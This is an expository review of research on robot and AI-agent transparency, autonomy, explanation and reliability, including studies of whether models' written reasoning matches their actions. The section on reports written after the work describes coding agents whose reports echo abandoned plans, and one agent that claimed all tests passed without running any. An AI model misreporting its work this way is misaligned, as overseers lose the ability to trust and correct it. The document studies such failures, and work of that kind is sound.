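| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Text the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Correct text raised success from 11.5 to 59.3 percent even though the instruction was still wrong. The text must have influenced which object the arm went for, but it did not fully control the arm, since success remained 38 percentage points below normal. In three other sets of tasks, where the goal is easier to infer from the scene or varies less, putting the wrong objects in the text lowered success by only three to six points.

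Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a much less encouraging result from the same model. For every text in which the model stated an intention to grasp or release something, they measured the gripper during the next ten movements. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 percent and hardly moved in 76.1 percent.

The problem is smaller than the 76.1 percent figure would imply. If the model writes "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still approaching the bowl, the gripper should not close yet, and if the arm is already holding the bowl, the gripper does not need to close. Movements that contradict the text are harder to explain. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed in 23.7 percent of cases and opened in only 8.7 percent.

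Replacing the text made no significant difference to the arm's success. In 100 trials, it succeeded 86 percent of the time with its own text, 89 percent with correct text, 90 percent with gibberish and 91 percent with none. The gripper's commands changed in about a fifth to a quarter of the steps where the text was altered, so the text had some effect, but the changes did not consistently match what the text said. Karnik and colleagues also used a second model to steer the text towards accurate statements. The share of correct claims about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69 to 90 percent, but the arm completed no more tasks.

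The two studies are compatible if the text affects which object the arm goes for but has little control over when the gripper opens and closes. The gripper study also used a correct instruction, so the text was less necessary. If the text does affect the choice of object more than the gripper's timing, a supervisor might learn something from "the stove is the target" and very little from "now releasing the pot". Researchers may have to test the faithfulness of a robot's text separately for each kind of statement.

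It also depends on the model. Karnik and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to its text. In one scene, it was about to drive through a yellow left-turn arrow because it had written about the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers replaced that text with one about the yellow arrow, it slowed towards a stop. Steering its reasoning in 300 difficult simulated drives reduced the share with a collision from 15.3 to 10.7 percent. But the same model wrote about yielding to a cyclist and didn't slow down, so good results in ordinary traffic do not guarantee a faithful account in an unusual situation, when a supervisor has most reason to read it.

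Engineers can make a robot's actions match its written plan more closely. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model controlling their robot arm could write a correct plan to pick up the soup but then make the arm grasp the cream cheese. They had the model propose ten sequences of movements, simulated the result of each, and used another AI model to find one that fulfilled the written plan. This performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods on new combinations of tasks. It also makes the text more faithful, because the plan helps determine which movements the robot carries out. But the method needs a good simulation of the robot's surroundings, which would be hard to obtain in a collapsed building, and it cannot help if all ten proposals are wrong.

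### Reports written after the work

A supervisor who was not watching has to rely on a report afterwards. The best evidence on reports that AI systems write about their own work comes from software agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers delegated programming tasks to AI agents. They compared each agent's stated plan and final report with an automatic log of its actions, such as reading and editing files and running commands.

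On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the agent's actions, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The low percentage is not alarming in itself, because a report that listed every file the agent opened would be useless as a summary.

A more worrying result is that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The measure is coarse, because it reduces everything to six types of action and most reports contain only a few claims, but the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

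Some agents also reported results without doing the work needed to establish them. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not estimate how common this is, because the language model they used to check claims agreed poorly with a human checker and was too lenient towards the agents.

The 9.4 percent figure does not apply to robots. A coding agent performs separate actions that can be counted in a log, but a robot may send its motors many commands a second, and a useful report would mention less than a tenth of them. The agents in the study also wrote about finished work, whereas some vision-language-action models write before they move, and many learned robots write no report.

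The risk of relying on the system's own summary does apply to any robot that uses a language model to report on its work. A search robot that planned to check six rooms, found one blocked and then reported "all rooms searched" would make the same kind of mistake as the agent that reported passing tests. To catch it, the operator needs a record that the language model did not write, such as a log of the robot's path and the areas its heat sensor covered.

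Such a record is harder to get for a robot than for a coding agent. The agent's log contains the commands it ran and what they returned. A robot's log of motor commands may show that it drove two metres into a room when in fact its tracks were slipping on rubble in the doorway. The operator therefore also needs sensor data, usually more than anyone has time to watch. Walker has developed ways to condense recordings from a mobile robot and an industrial picking station into short summaries of what went wrong, which a supervisor can check against the original recording.

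## Do people do better with an autonomous robot that reveals its reasoning?

Displays, written reasons and logs are worth having if they help people make better decisions. A hospital could test this by giving half its porters a delivery cart that displays its reasons and the other half the same cart with a blank screen. The comparison would show whether the reasons help, but not whether they help more as the cart becomes more autonomous. To find that out, the hospital would have to repeat the comparison with a less autonomous cart and subtract one benefit from the other:

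growth in benefit = benefit of reasons at high autonomy − benefit of reasons at low autonomy

Suppose that when the cart chooses only its route, porters catch 70 percent of its mistakes if it gives no reasons and 76 percent if it does. When it also chooses its own errands, they catch 60 percent without reasons and 75 percent with them. Giving reasons raises the catch rate by 6 percentage points for the less autonomous cart and by 15 for the more autonomous one, so the benefit is 9 points larger with more autonomy.

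Growth in the benefit is harder to measure than the benefit itself because it depends on four uncertain averages. If each porter tries only one of the four combinations, measuring the growth as precisely as the average benefit takes four times as many porters. Many experiments with robots involve only a few dozen people, so they could easily miss real growth.

### A silent partner with more and more autonomy

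In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) varied autonomy over four levels but kept transparency low. They used a software agent instead of a robot. The agent moved its own figure around a simulated building. Twenty-four students each worked with it to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The student and the agent could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent never made a mistake, and it reported only that it had finished a task.

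| Level | What the student told the agent to do | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver it | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

Johnson and colleagues expected the agent to become less of a burden as its autonomy increased, but also harder to follow, so that teams would do best somewhere below the highest level. The first two predictions came true. Students found the more autonomous agent less demanding and gave it fewer commands, but they were less aware of what it was doing and would do next. (They ranked the four levels, which gives their order but not the size of the differences.)

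The evidence for the third prediction is weaker. The average completion time fell and then rose again as autonomy increased, but the differences were not significant. Johnson and colleagues add that the highest level was not the fastest for 83 percent of the 24 students. This is weak support, because if all four levels were equally good, the same would be true for about 75 percent of the students, which is only two fewer people.

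The errors are more informative. At level 4, the student and the agent spent time carrying blocks of the same colour, which hardly ever happened at the other levels. The agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often. Teams lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at level 4, although ten is too few to rely on. When asked which team had performed best, 63 percent of the students chose level 3 and 17 percent chose level 4. Some said they could anticipate the agent at level 3, or that it was automatic but left them in control.

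Johnson and colleagues attribute the errors at level 4 to the agent's opacity, meaning that the student working with it could not keep track of its state and actions. They acknowledge that level 4 was also the only level at which the agent chose its own block, and so the only one at which the two could easily choose the same block. To avoid that, the student had to know which block the agent had chosen. A message such as "fetching the red block" would probably have been enough, without explaining why the agent had picked red.

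The experiment therefore supports the view that people lose track of a partner as it becomes more autonomous. But nobody received the missing message, so the experiment can't show how much transparency would have helped, or whether it would have helped more at level 4 than at level 3.

Because the agent never made mistakes, the experiment also didn't test failures, when autonomy may do the most harm. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) concluded in the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect that people with more automation cope worse when it fails. If they are right, there is more harm for transparency to prevent in a highly automated system. However, a comparison of degrees of automation can't show that a better display would prevent it.

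### Explanations at two levels of autonomy

Wang, Yuan and Rau (2024) varied both autonomy and explanation in an experiment reported in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. Forty-eight people played a modified game of Mahjong with a software agent that helped them make decisions. Each person worked with a more and a less autonomous version of the agent, and received one of three kinds of explanation. Broadly, a global explanation describes how a system makes decisions in general, a deductive one derives a particular decision from rules or facts, and a contrastive one gives the reason for choosing one option over another.

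People found the global explanation the easiest to understand, and it required the least mental effort. The contrastive explanation required the most effort, but people who received it considered the agent the most competent and felt the most emotional trust in it. People had more faith in the more autonomous agent and found it less demanding, although their interaction with it was less fluent.

All three groups received explanations, so the experiment shows which kind people prefer for different purposes but not whether any kind is better than none. It therefore can't show whether the benefit of explaining grows with autonomy. Measuring that benefit would require a fourth group that played with a silent agent.

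Verhagen (2026) came closer to such a test in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. Seventy-two people supervised two simulated firefighting agents, one after the other, in tasks based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its robot. Each agent searched 14 offices for victims and fires. Some decisions were morally sensitive, such as whether to send firefighters into danger to rescue a critically injured victim.

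The agents scored the sensitivity of each decision and gave the most sensitive ones to the human. Verhagen derived the scoring formulas from a survey of 54 people. For sending in a rescuer, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until the building could collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

For example, if the building could collapse in 40 minutes, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source, the score is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. The less autonomous agent handed over every decision that scored above 3.5, so it would leave this one to the human. The more autonomous agent handed over only those above 5.0, so it would make this one itself. With either agent, the human could take a decision back or return it to the agent.

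Everyone saw the situation, the options, the sensitivity score and who was due to decide. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw how much each factor had contributed to the score, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

Autonomy made more difference than explanation. Moral trust, which covers qualities such as being ethical and sincere, was lower for the more autonomous agent (5.4 against 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 7). People also agreed less with its division of decisions and had less control over it. The extra explanations had no significant effect on trust or control. But people who saw the possible consequences reassigned decisions more often than the other two groups did, mainly by taking them back from the agent.

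Verhagen tested whether the effect of explanations depended on autonomy for two measures of trust, two of agreement and one of control, and found no significant result. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that explanations matter more when a machine is more autonomous, but it is weak. Only about 24 people received each explanation. They also all had a good deal of information already, so the experiment tested the value of adding explanations to a fairly transparent agent.

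A finer breakdown does hint that the effect of seeing the consequences grows with the agent's autonomy. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions than the others did. The gap was modest with the less autonomous agent, but with the more autonomous agent it widened for decisions that scored above 4.1. The less autonomous agent had already handed over everything above 3.5, so people had no sensitive decisions to take back. Knowing the consequences can change who decides only when the agent has kept the decision, and a more autonomous agent keeps more decisions.

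It is less clear that taking these decisions back improved anything. Verhagen treated doing so as correct for decisions that scored 4.2 or more, because at about that score people in the survey became uncomfortable with leaving the decision to an agent. This is a standard of acceptability, and people supervising the more autonomous agent intervened in only 27 percent of the cases in which it called for them to do so. The number of victims rescued doesn't show whether intervening helped either, because most people rescued all of them, and neither autonomy nor explanation made a significant difference.

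People often failed to notice how much the agents decided. The less autonomous agent left 71 percent of the decisions to participants and the more autonomous one left 19 percent, but only 38 of the 72 participants reported a difference between the two. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

People also had a lot left to learn about how the agents worked. Verhagen's measure of control was the lowest of five scores, on the reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. Understanding of the agent was the lowest score in 39 percent of cases, more often than any of the other four. So the explanations failed to increase control, but not because people already understood the agent well enough.

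Other experiments in Verhagen's thesis suggest that the effects of transparency depend on how much a person and an agent rely on each other's work. This reliance may explain the errors with Johnson's silent agent better than autonomy does. The student and the agent shared one list of blocks, so each had to know what the other was fetching. If they had worked on separate lists in separate buildings, they could have avoided duplicating work even with an equally autonomous agent. A hospital cart that shares its errands with a porter may need to reveal more than an equally autonomous cart that does all the errands itself.

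Neither experiment that combined explanations with different levels of autonomy found that explanations improved people's performance more as autonomy increased. The clearest sign that the effect of an explanation grows with autonomy is still Kim and Hinds's early result that an explanation reduced blame more when a robot was more autonomous.

### More information at one level of autonomy

Many more researchers have varied how much a machine reveals while keeping its autonomy fixed. Their experiments can show whether revealing more helps people and what kind of information helps, but not whether the benefit grows with autonomy.

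*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, compares five early studies of this type. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, people directed unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one of two plans, and the person chose which to follow. The simplest display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The fullest also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

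| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

These are some of the best results for transparency because both columns rise together, which means people got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If the reasons had only made people trust the agent more, they would have accepted more good recommendations but rejected fewer bad ones. If good and bad recommendations were equally common, the share of correct decisions would rise from about 66 percent with the simplest display to 77 percent with reasons and 85 percent with uncertainty as well. Information about uncertainty helped mainly with bad recommendations, probably because it gave people a specific reason to doubt them. People did not take longer to decide or report a higher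 workload.

But more information does not always help. In an experiment by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), which Bhaskara also reviews, people guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent recommended changes of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area, and a third group saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago the report of that reason had arrived. The second group accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than either of the others, so adding the age of the report removed the benefit of showing the reason.

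Bhaskara suggests that too much information can overwhelm people and make them complacent. But the added detail, the age of a report, may have caused trouble because it was ambiguous, even if there was not too much to read. Knowing how old a report of fog is doesn't tell people whether the fog has cleared. Similarly, a porter who reads that a corridor was blocked an hour ago may be less sure what to do than one who reads only that it is blocked.

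The same experiment shows why trust is a poor measure of a display's quality. People who saw the recommendation and the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but they trusted the agent significantly less than people who saw the age of the report too. They also rated the display as less usable than both of the other groups did. Someone who had chosen the display by asking people which agent they trusted, or which screen they liked, would have rejected the one that worked best. (The overall difference in trust between the three groups was not significant, so the result for usability is firmer.)

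In another study by Wright and co-workers (2015), people planned routes for a team of soldiers. In the first experiment, extra information made no difference to the team's use of resources. In the second, which added a robot to the team, people used less fuel when they saw the agent's reasons, but fuel use rose again when they also saw predictions of how each route would affect supplies. They also spent longer at each checkpoint when the agent showed its reasons. For a porter with a queue of carts to check, such delays could reduce the benefit.

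In the experiments by Mercado and colleagues and on the convoy, the machine only gave recommendations and the person made the final choice. That is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, well below a machine that acts first and reports afterwards. So some of the best evidence that revealing reasons improves decisions comes from machines with rather little autonomy. People may still need reasons more at higher levels, but this evidence shows that they can benefit a great deal from them at lower ones.

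### Awareness of a robot that acts by itself

The US Army studied the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers and chooses its own actions. In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), participants watched the mule travel a route with obstacles while also looking out for a target. When the mule met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the participants answered questions about the mule's status, its reasons and the likely outcome of its action.

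According to Bhaskara's account, adding predictions to the display helped people understand the mule's reasons and future, and made them trust it more. They knew its status equally well with every display, and their workload did not differ. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) also reports that transparency affected situation awareness and trust, but not workload or how usable people found the display.

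The 2016 results are weaker evidence of information overload than the convoy experiment, in which the fullest display did significantly worse. Bhaskara takes them as a sign that adding uncertainty gave people too much information, because the fullest display was not significantly better than the simpler ones. But it was also not significantly worse than the display with predictions, so the small drop in scores may be due to chance.

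People in the mule study had to keep track of the robot but not correct it. Their answers show that they understood more, but not that they would have made better decisions. A follow-up in which people could recall or redirect the mule would test whether the added understanding improves their decisions.

Bhaskara also found that the other four studies didn't measure situation awareness or how accurately people understood the way the machine works. Researchers expect transparency to improve decisions by improving this understanding. People who made better decisions in those studies may have understood the agent better in general, or they may simply have found the relevant fact on the screen. The difference matters when the display fails or a new situation arises. With the screen off, a porter can still plan for wet floors after learning that the cart ignores them, but not after learning only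 to look for a warning.

### Showing the goal or everything the robot believes

In Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, the person and the robot controlled the same arm at the same time. Twenty-five people used a joystick to guide the arm as it put bottles and condiments on shelves and sorted rubbish into recycling bins. The robot inferred from the joystick and its camera which object the person wanted, and then combined its own command with theirs:

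movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The value of α lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. Suppose the person pushes towards a cup on the right at full speed, while the robot predicts they want a bottle on the left. Counting right as +1 and left as −1, an α of 0.3 gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the arm moves slowly right. An α of 0.8 gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the arm moves left against the person's wishes, and without feedback they can only guess why.

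The formula also suggests that showing the robot's guess becomes more useful as the robot gains influence. If α is 0, the guess has no effect on the arm, so there is no point in showing it. But Belsare and colleagues did not test different settings of the controller, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit keeps rising at high values of α.

Each person did both tasks in six ways. In the first, they used the joystick without help from the robot. In the second, the robot helped but gave no feedback. The other four added one type of feedback each:

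- a box on a screen around the object the robot believed the person wanted
- boxes around all the possible objects, with the robot's confidence in each
- a spoken name whenever the robot's guess changed
- spoken confidence figures for every object above 40 percent

All four types of feedback significantly increased how much of the time the robot's guess matched the person's goal. They also reduced the number of times the guess changed, which the researchers used to measure how much people had to correct the robot. The robot ran the same software in every case, so the improvement must have come from how people moved the joystick. For example, someone who wanted the cup but saw a box around the bottle could steer more clearly towards the cup until the box moved.

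The four types did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Showing everything the robot believed therefore brought no reliable gain over showing its best guess, although 25 people are too few to rule out a small one. People's preferences were much clearer, and they changed with the task:

| Preferred way of working | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 4% | 8% |
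| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Spoken guess | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken confidence figures | 0% | 8% |
| One box | 24% | 48% |
| All boxes with confidence | 52% | 16% |

The sorting task had more objects and clutter, so the screen with all the boxes was harder to read. One participant who had liked the confidence figures while shelving said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Speech was more distracting, because people could ignore a number on the screen but had to listen to a sentence while steering. One participant found the spoken confidence figures so distracting that they could not concentrate.

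Feedback increased trust less consistently than it improved coordination. In the sorting task, the single box raised trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale, the only significant increase in the study. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task. But the same box raised trust nearly as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, so the tasks may differ less than the significance tests suggest.

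The study reports how well people and the robot coordinated, but not whether people finished faster or put more objects in the right place. The participants came from a university campus, and the researchers still want to test people with motor impairments, who are among the main users of such arms. These users could need much more effort to steer more clearly when the robot guesses wrong.

The most useful information was the robot's current goal, not the reasoning behind it. The box showed that the robot was heading for the bottle, but not why. Johnson's students didn't know the agent's goal when it chose a block without telling them. For people who work alongside a robot and can correct it within seconds, knowing its goal may often be enough. An engineer trying to find out why the robot keeps mistaking cups for bottles would need more information, but none of the participants had to do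 this kind of work.

### When an explanation makes people follow a faulty robot

A robot can also give a reason that changes people's behaviour without helping them judge whether it is right. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, using a simulated office and participants recruited online. A robot first led each person to a meeting room by an obviously bad route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran left while the robot pointed to an exit on the right and displayed one of four messages. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment in which the robot had displayed nothing.

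| Message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| ... because I am a robot? | 25% |
| ... because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| ... because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" has the form of a reason but tells people nothing they can't see. About twice as many people followed the robot when it gave this reason as when it gave no message, but with around 60 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. The reason also did hardly better than the plain invitation. These results are therefore little evidence that an empty reason is enough to persuade people.

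Compared with the plain invitation, the message about the closest exit doubled the share of people who followed the robot, a significant difference. Yet both exits were equally far away, and people had just watched the robot take a bad route. They could not check its statement, so a robot that was wrong about the exit could have persuaded them just as effectively with the same words.

Following the robot did no harm in this simulation, because its exit was as good as the crowd's. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can make people rely more on a robot that has visibly made mistakes, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to follow it. Nayyar and colleagues would have needed to block the robot's exit in some trials to find out whether the message led people into danger. They had planned to repeat the experiment with physical robots, but the Covid-19 pandemic prevented them.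 Testing with physical robots matters because far more people followed a faulty robot in the earlier experiment with real smoke than in this simulation.

In a second experiment, a longer explanation did not persuade more people to follow the robot. The robot displayed either the short message about the closest exit or a longer one, which added that it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. Of the people who saw the short message, 42 percent followed the robot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the long message took about seven seconds longer to get out, so a thorough explanation could delay people in a fire.

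The contrast with Mercado's experiment suggests that an explanation is useful, and not merely persuasive, when people can check it against what they know. Mercado's participants could compare the agent's reasons with what they knew about the mission, and they became better at rejecting its bad plans. Nayyar's participants had no way to check what the robot told them, and neither did the people in the virtual military mission by Kox and colleagues.

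*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) examined transparency and unreliability together. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that people's confidence in the robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it was transparent about its reasoning. This drop does not necessarily mean that transparency failed, because people ought to become less confident if one mistake makes another more likely. A display that kept their confidence high regardless would encourage overtrust.

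## Can evidence of reliability take the place of understanding?

A hospital might reasonably prefer a robotic delivery cart that makes fewer mistakes to one that explains its decisions better. Most people use lifts without knowing how the brakes work, fly with pilots whose reasoning they never hear, and take medicines whose effects they could not explain. They rely on testing, licensing and long safety records. If such evidence is enough for airline passengers, a hospital porter may not need to understand a cart's decisions either. Greater autonomy would then be a reason to test robots more thoroughly rather than make them more transparent.

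### The argument from medicine

Doctors often use treatments that even experts can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trials and experience justify using both drugs. A convincing explanation can also lead doctors to do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

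*The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on opaque machine-learning models, calls the corresponding view of AI "reliabilism". Its proponents hold that accuracy matters more than explainability, and that doctors should judge a program by the same standards of evidence as any other medical intervention. On their view, someone who accepts lithium because of its trial results can't consistently reject an equally well-tested program just because nobody can explain its outputs.

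Proponents of transparency rarely calculate how many mistakes understanding a robot must prevent to make up for lower reliability. Suppose the hospital can buy a cart with readable rules that delivers 92 percent of its loads correctly, or one with a learned policy that delivers 97 percent correctly. With 200 deliveries a day, the readable cart makes 16 mistakes and the other makes six. Assuming all mistakes are equally serious, the readable cart is the better choice only if understanding it lets the porter prevent at least ten more mistakes a day than they could with the opaque one.

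### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a detailed version of this view for computer simulations. A simulation can go through more steps than anyone could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe very few.

Durán and Formanek's solution, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A lucky cup from a bad machine is no sign that the next will be good, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another, and the drinker doesn't have to know how it works.

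Goldman's theory also doesn't require the drinker to have checked that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect researchers to give reasons for considering a simulation reliable. They identify four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the real world. Engineers could check the arithmetic of the hospital cart's route planner, then compare its predicted arrival times with real ones.
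- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is a reason to believe the timing.
- A history of successes and failures with the techniques used to build the simulation.
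- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Most of these sources require someone to understand part of the system. Engineers can't verify a program without knowing what it should compute, and experts can't approve assumptions they haven't seen. Under computational reliabilism, therefore, users don't need to understand the system, but the people who vouch for it still do.

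In a later chapter, Durán extends the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. The theory applies less well to a robot with a learned policy. Engineers have no written model of the task to verify such a policy against, so the evidence that it is reliable comes mostly from tests of what the robot does.

### What a good record leaves out

A record supports predictions only about similar situations. Durán and Formanek accept this, and warn that a technique with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. How much a record proves also depends on its length. If every delivery has the same independent chance p of failing, the chance that n deliveries in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

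highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

A hospital cart that has made 1,000 deliveries without a mistake could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If only 20 of those deliveries took place at night on a wet floor, the failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 14 percent. The cart has no record in a wing of the hospital that opened yesterday.

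Changing the robot can also make its record obsolete. If engineers retrain the cart's learned policy, the 1,000 perfect deliveries are evidence about a policy the hospital no longer uses. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper mainly about software agents, points out that evidence may no longer apply after a model is updated or its surroundings change, and proposes testing how quickly an organisation notices.

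Understanding can help in situations that the robot's record doesn't cover. A porter who knows that the cart follows a stored map can predict trouble in the new wing before the first delivery. The prediction may be wrong, as the surgeons' theory was, but the hospital can use it to decide what to test first.

A system can also be reliable for one purpose and dangerous for another. Researchers found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. The ratings were accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away the people intensive care helped most. Reliabilists can rightly reply that the hospital should have tested the network for that decision, but someone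 would first have to notice that deciding who needs intensive care is a different task from predicting who will die.

A record may also fail to show a supervisor when to step in. In the earlier worked example, the cart was right more often than the porter overall, but the porter did better in abnormal conditions. The overall figures alone would suggest that the porter should never override the cart. Reliabilists can meet much of this objection by keeping more detailed records, with separate figures for normal and abnormal conditions. The porter would still have to recognise which conditions the cart was in, and the figures would cover only the conditions that somebody had thought to separate.

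Supervising a robot is different from riding in a lift. Passengers have nothing to decide once the doors close, so an explanation of the brakes would not help them. A technician who has to decide whether to take the lift out of service does need to know how it works. A porter who can override a cart is more like the technician, because the porter also has to decide whether to intervene. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people responsible for a computational system can't simply assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. The hospital that runs a lift therefore can't leave the checking to someone else, as its passengers can.

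Pilots are a poor comparison for other reasons. Dykstra gives four differences between relying on people and relying on software agents:

- People can be held responsible. Investigators can question a pilot, and a regulator can withdraw the pilot's licence.
- People work at a pace that meetings and audits can keep up with.
- Outsiders have to deceive a person to influence their judgement, but can steer an agent just by altering the documents or data it reads.
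- People often say when they are unsure, while current AI systems sound much the same whether they are right or wrong.

These differences don't all matter equally for robots. Corridors limit how many trips a cart can make, so its pace is less of a problem than a coding agent's. But a regulator can't hold the cart accountable, and someone who altered the stock records could send it to the wrong ward.

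### Trust when full understanding is impractical

Lee and See point out that trust guides reliance when people can't fully understand a machine. This suggests another reason to doubt that understanding must grow with autonomy. As a robot makes more decisions in less predictable places, understanding all of it becomes less realistic. On this view, people need trust more as a robot becomes more autonomous because they can't fully understand it.

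Trust still needs a basis, and Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can provide one: how well a machine performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. A delivery record covers only performance. A porter who also knows that the cart was designed for indoor use has a reason not to send it across an icy car park, even if it has never failed. Lee and See recommend that designers show a machine's past performance and present the intermediate results of its calculations in a form operators can understand. They therefore support some transparency, because they think partial understanding can make trust more accurate.

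Joanna Bryson's research group at the University of Bath has made nearly the opposite claim. In *What's that robot thinking?*, Wortham argues that if robots become more transparent, "we won't need to trust them" because we will always know what they are doing. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) argue more carefully that people need trust only when a robot is not fully transparent.

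Transparency alone does not make trust unnecessary. A porter who can see that a robot cart is taking blood to ward 6 by lift B still relies on the lift and the wheels to work. The porter could do without trust only by foreseeing and preventing every failure, which takes more than knowing what the cart is doing.

The group's own experiments show that people are far from having that kind of knowledge. Even viewers who saw a live diagram of the R5 robot's decisions only partly understood what it was doing. Wortham adds that they were twice as sure as other viewers that the robot was "thinking". The diagram gave them a better idea of what R5 was doing, but it may also have made the robot seem more like it had a mind.

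The group sometimes accepts people's trust in robots. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson describe patients who keep using a health-care robot because they don't realise it has malfunctioned, and they call for calibrated trust in such high-risk settings. For companion robots, Wortham and Theodorou suggest that transparency could be a disadvantage. A lonely person may benefit from believing that the robot cares about them, and seeing how it works could spoil the effect. Their hypothesis concerns how people feel about a robot, not how well they can supervise it.

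Lee and See and the Bath group disagree less if "understanding" means knowing enough to make a particular decision. A porter can know enough to decide whether to recall the cart and still have to trust the parts of its operation they don't understand.

### Agreeing on limits beforehand

People can also need less understanding during the work if they settle more in advance. Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, argues in *Delegation and Transparency* (2014) that a person who follows everything a machine does, and why, saves no effort by using it. But if people agree with the machine on goals and limits when they hand over a task, they know what to expect, and the machine has less to explain later.

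For example, the porter and the cart's software could agree each morning that the cart may restock saline and linen, must use the service lifts, and must not arrive more than 20 minutes late. If 190 of its 200 trips stay within these limits, the porter needs to hear about only the other ten. The porter would know what the cart was allowed to do on the 190 trips without knowing how it chose their order.

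Dykstra recommends something similar for software agents, with two added conditions. Accountable people have to set the limits in advance, because an agent that decides for itself which actions need approval has no real limits. The agent's permissions should also shrink when there is less evidence that it is reliable. For example, a hospital could let the cart carry blood unsupervised in the corridors where it has made 1,000 good deliveries, but require approval in the new wing.

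With this approach, people need some of that understanding earlier, when they set the cart's limits. They can set some limits, such as a maximum delay, without knowing how the cart decides, but other limits depend on that knowledge. For example, nobody would think to forbid blood deliveries after a ward has moved unless they knew that the cart relied on a stored map.

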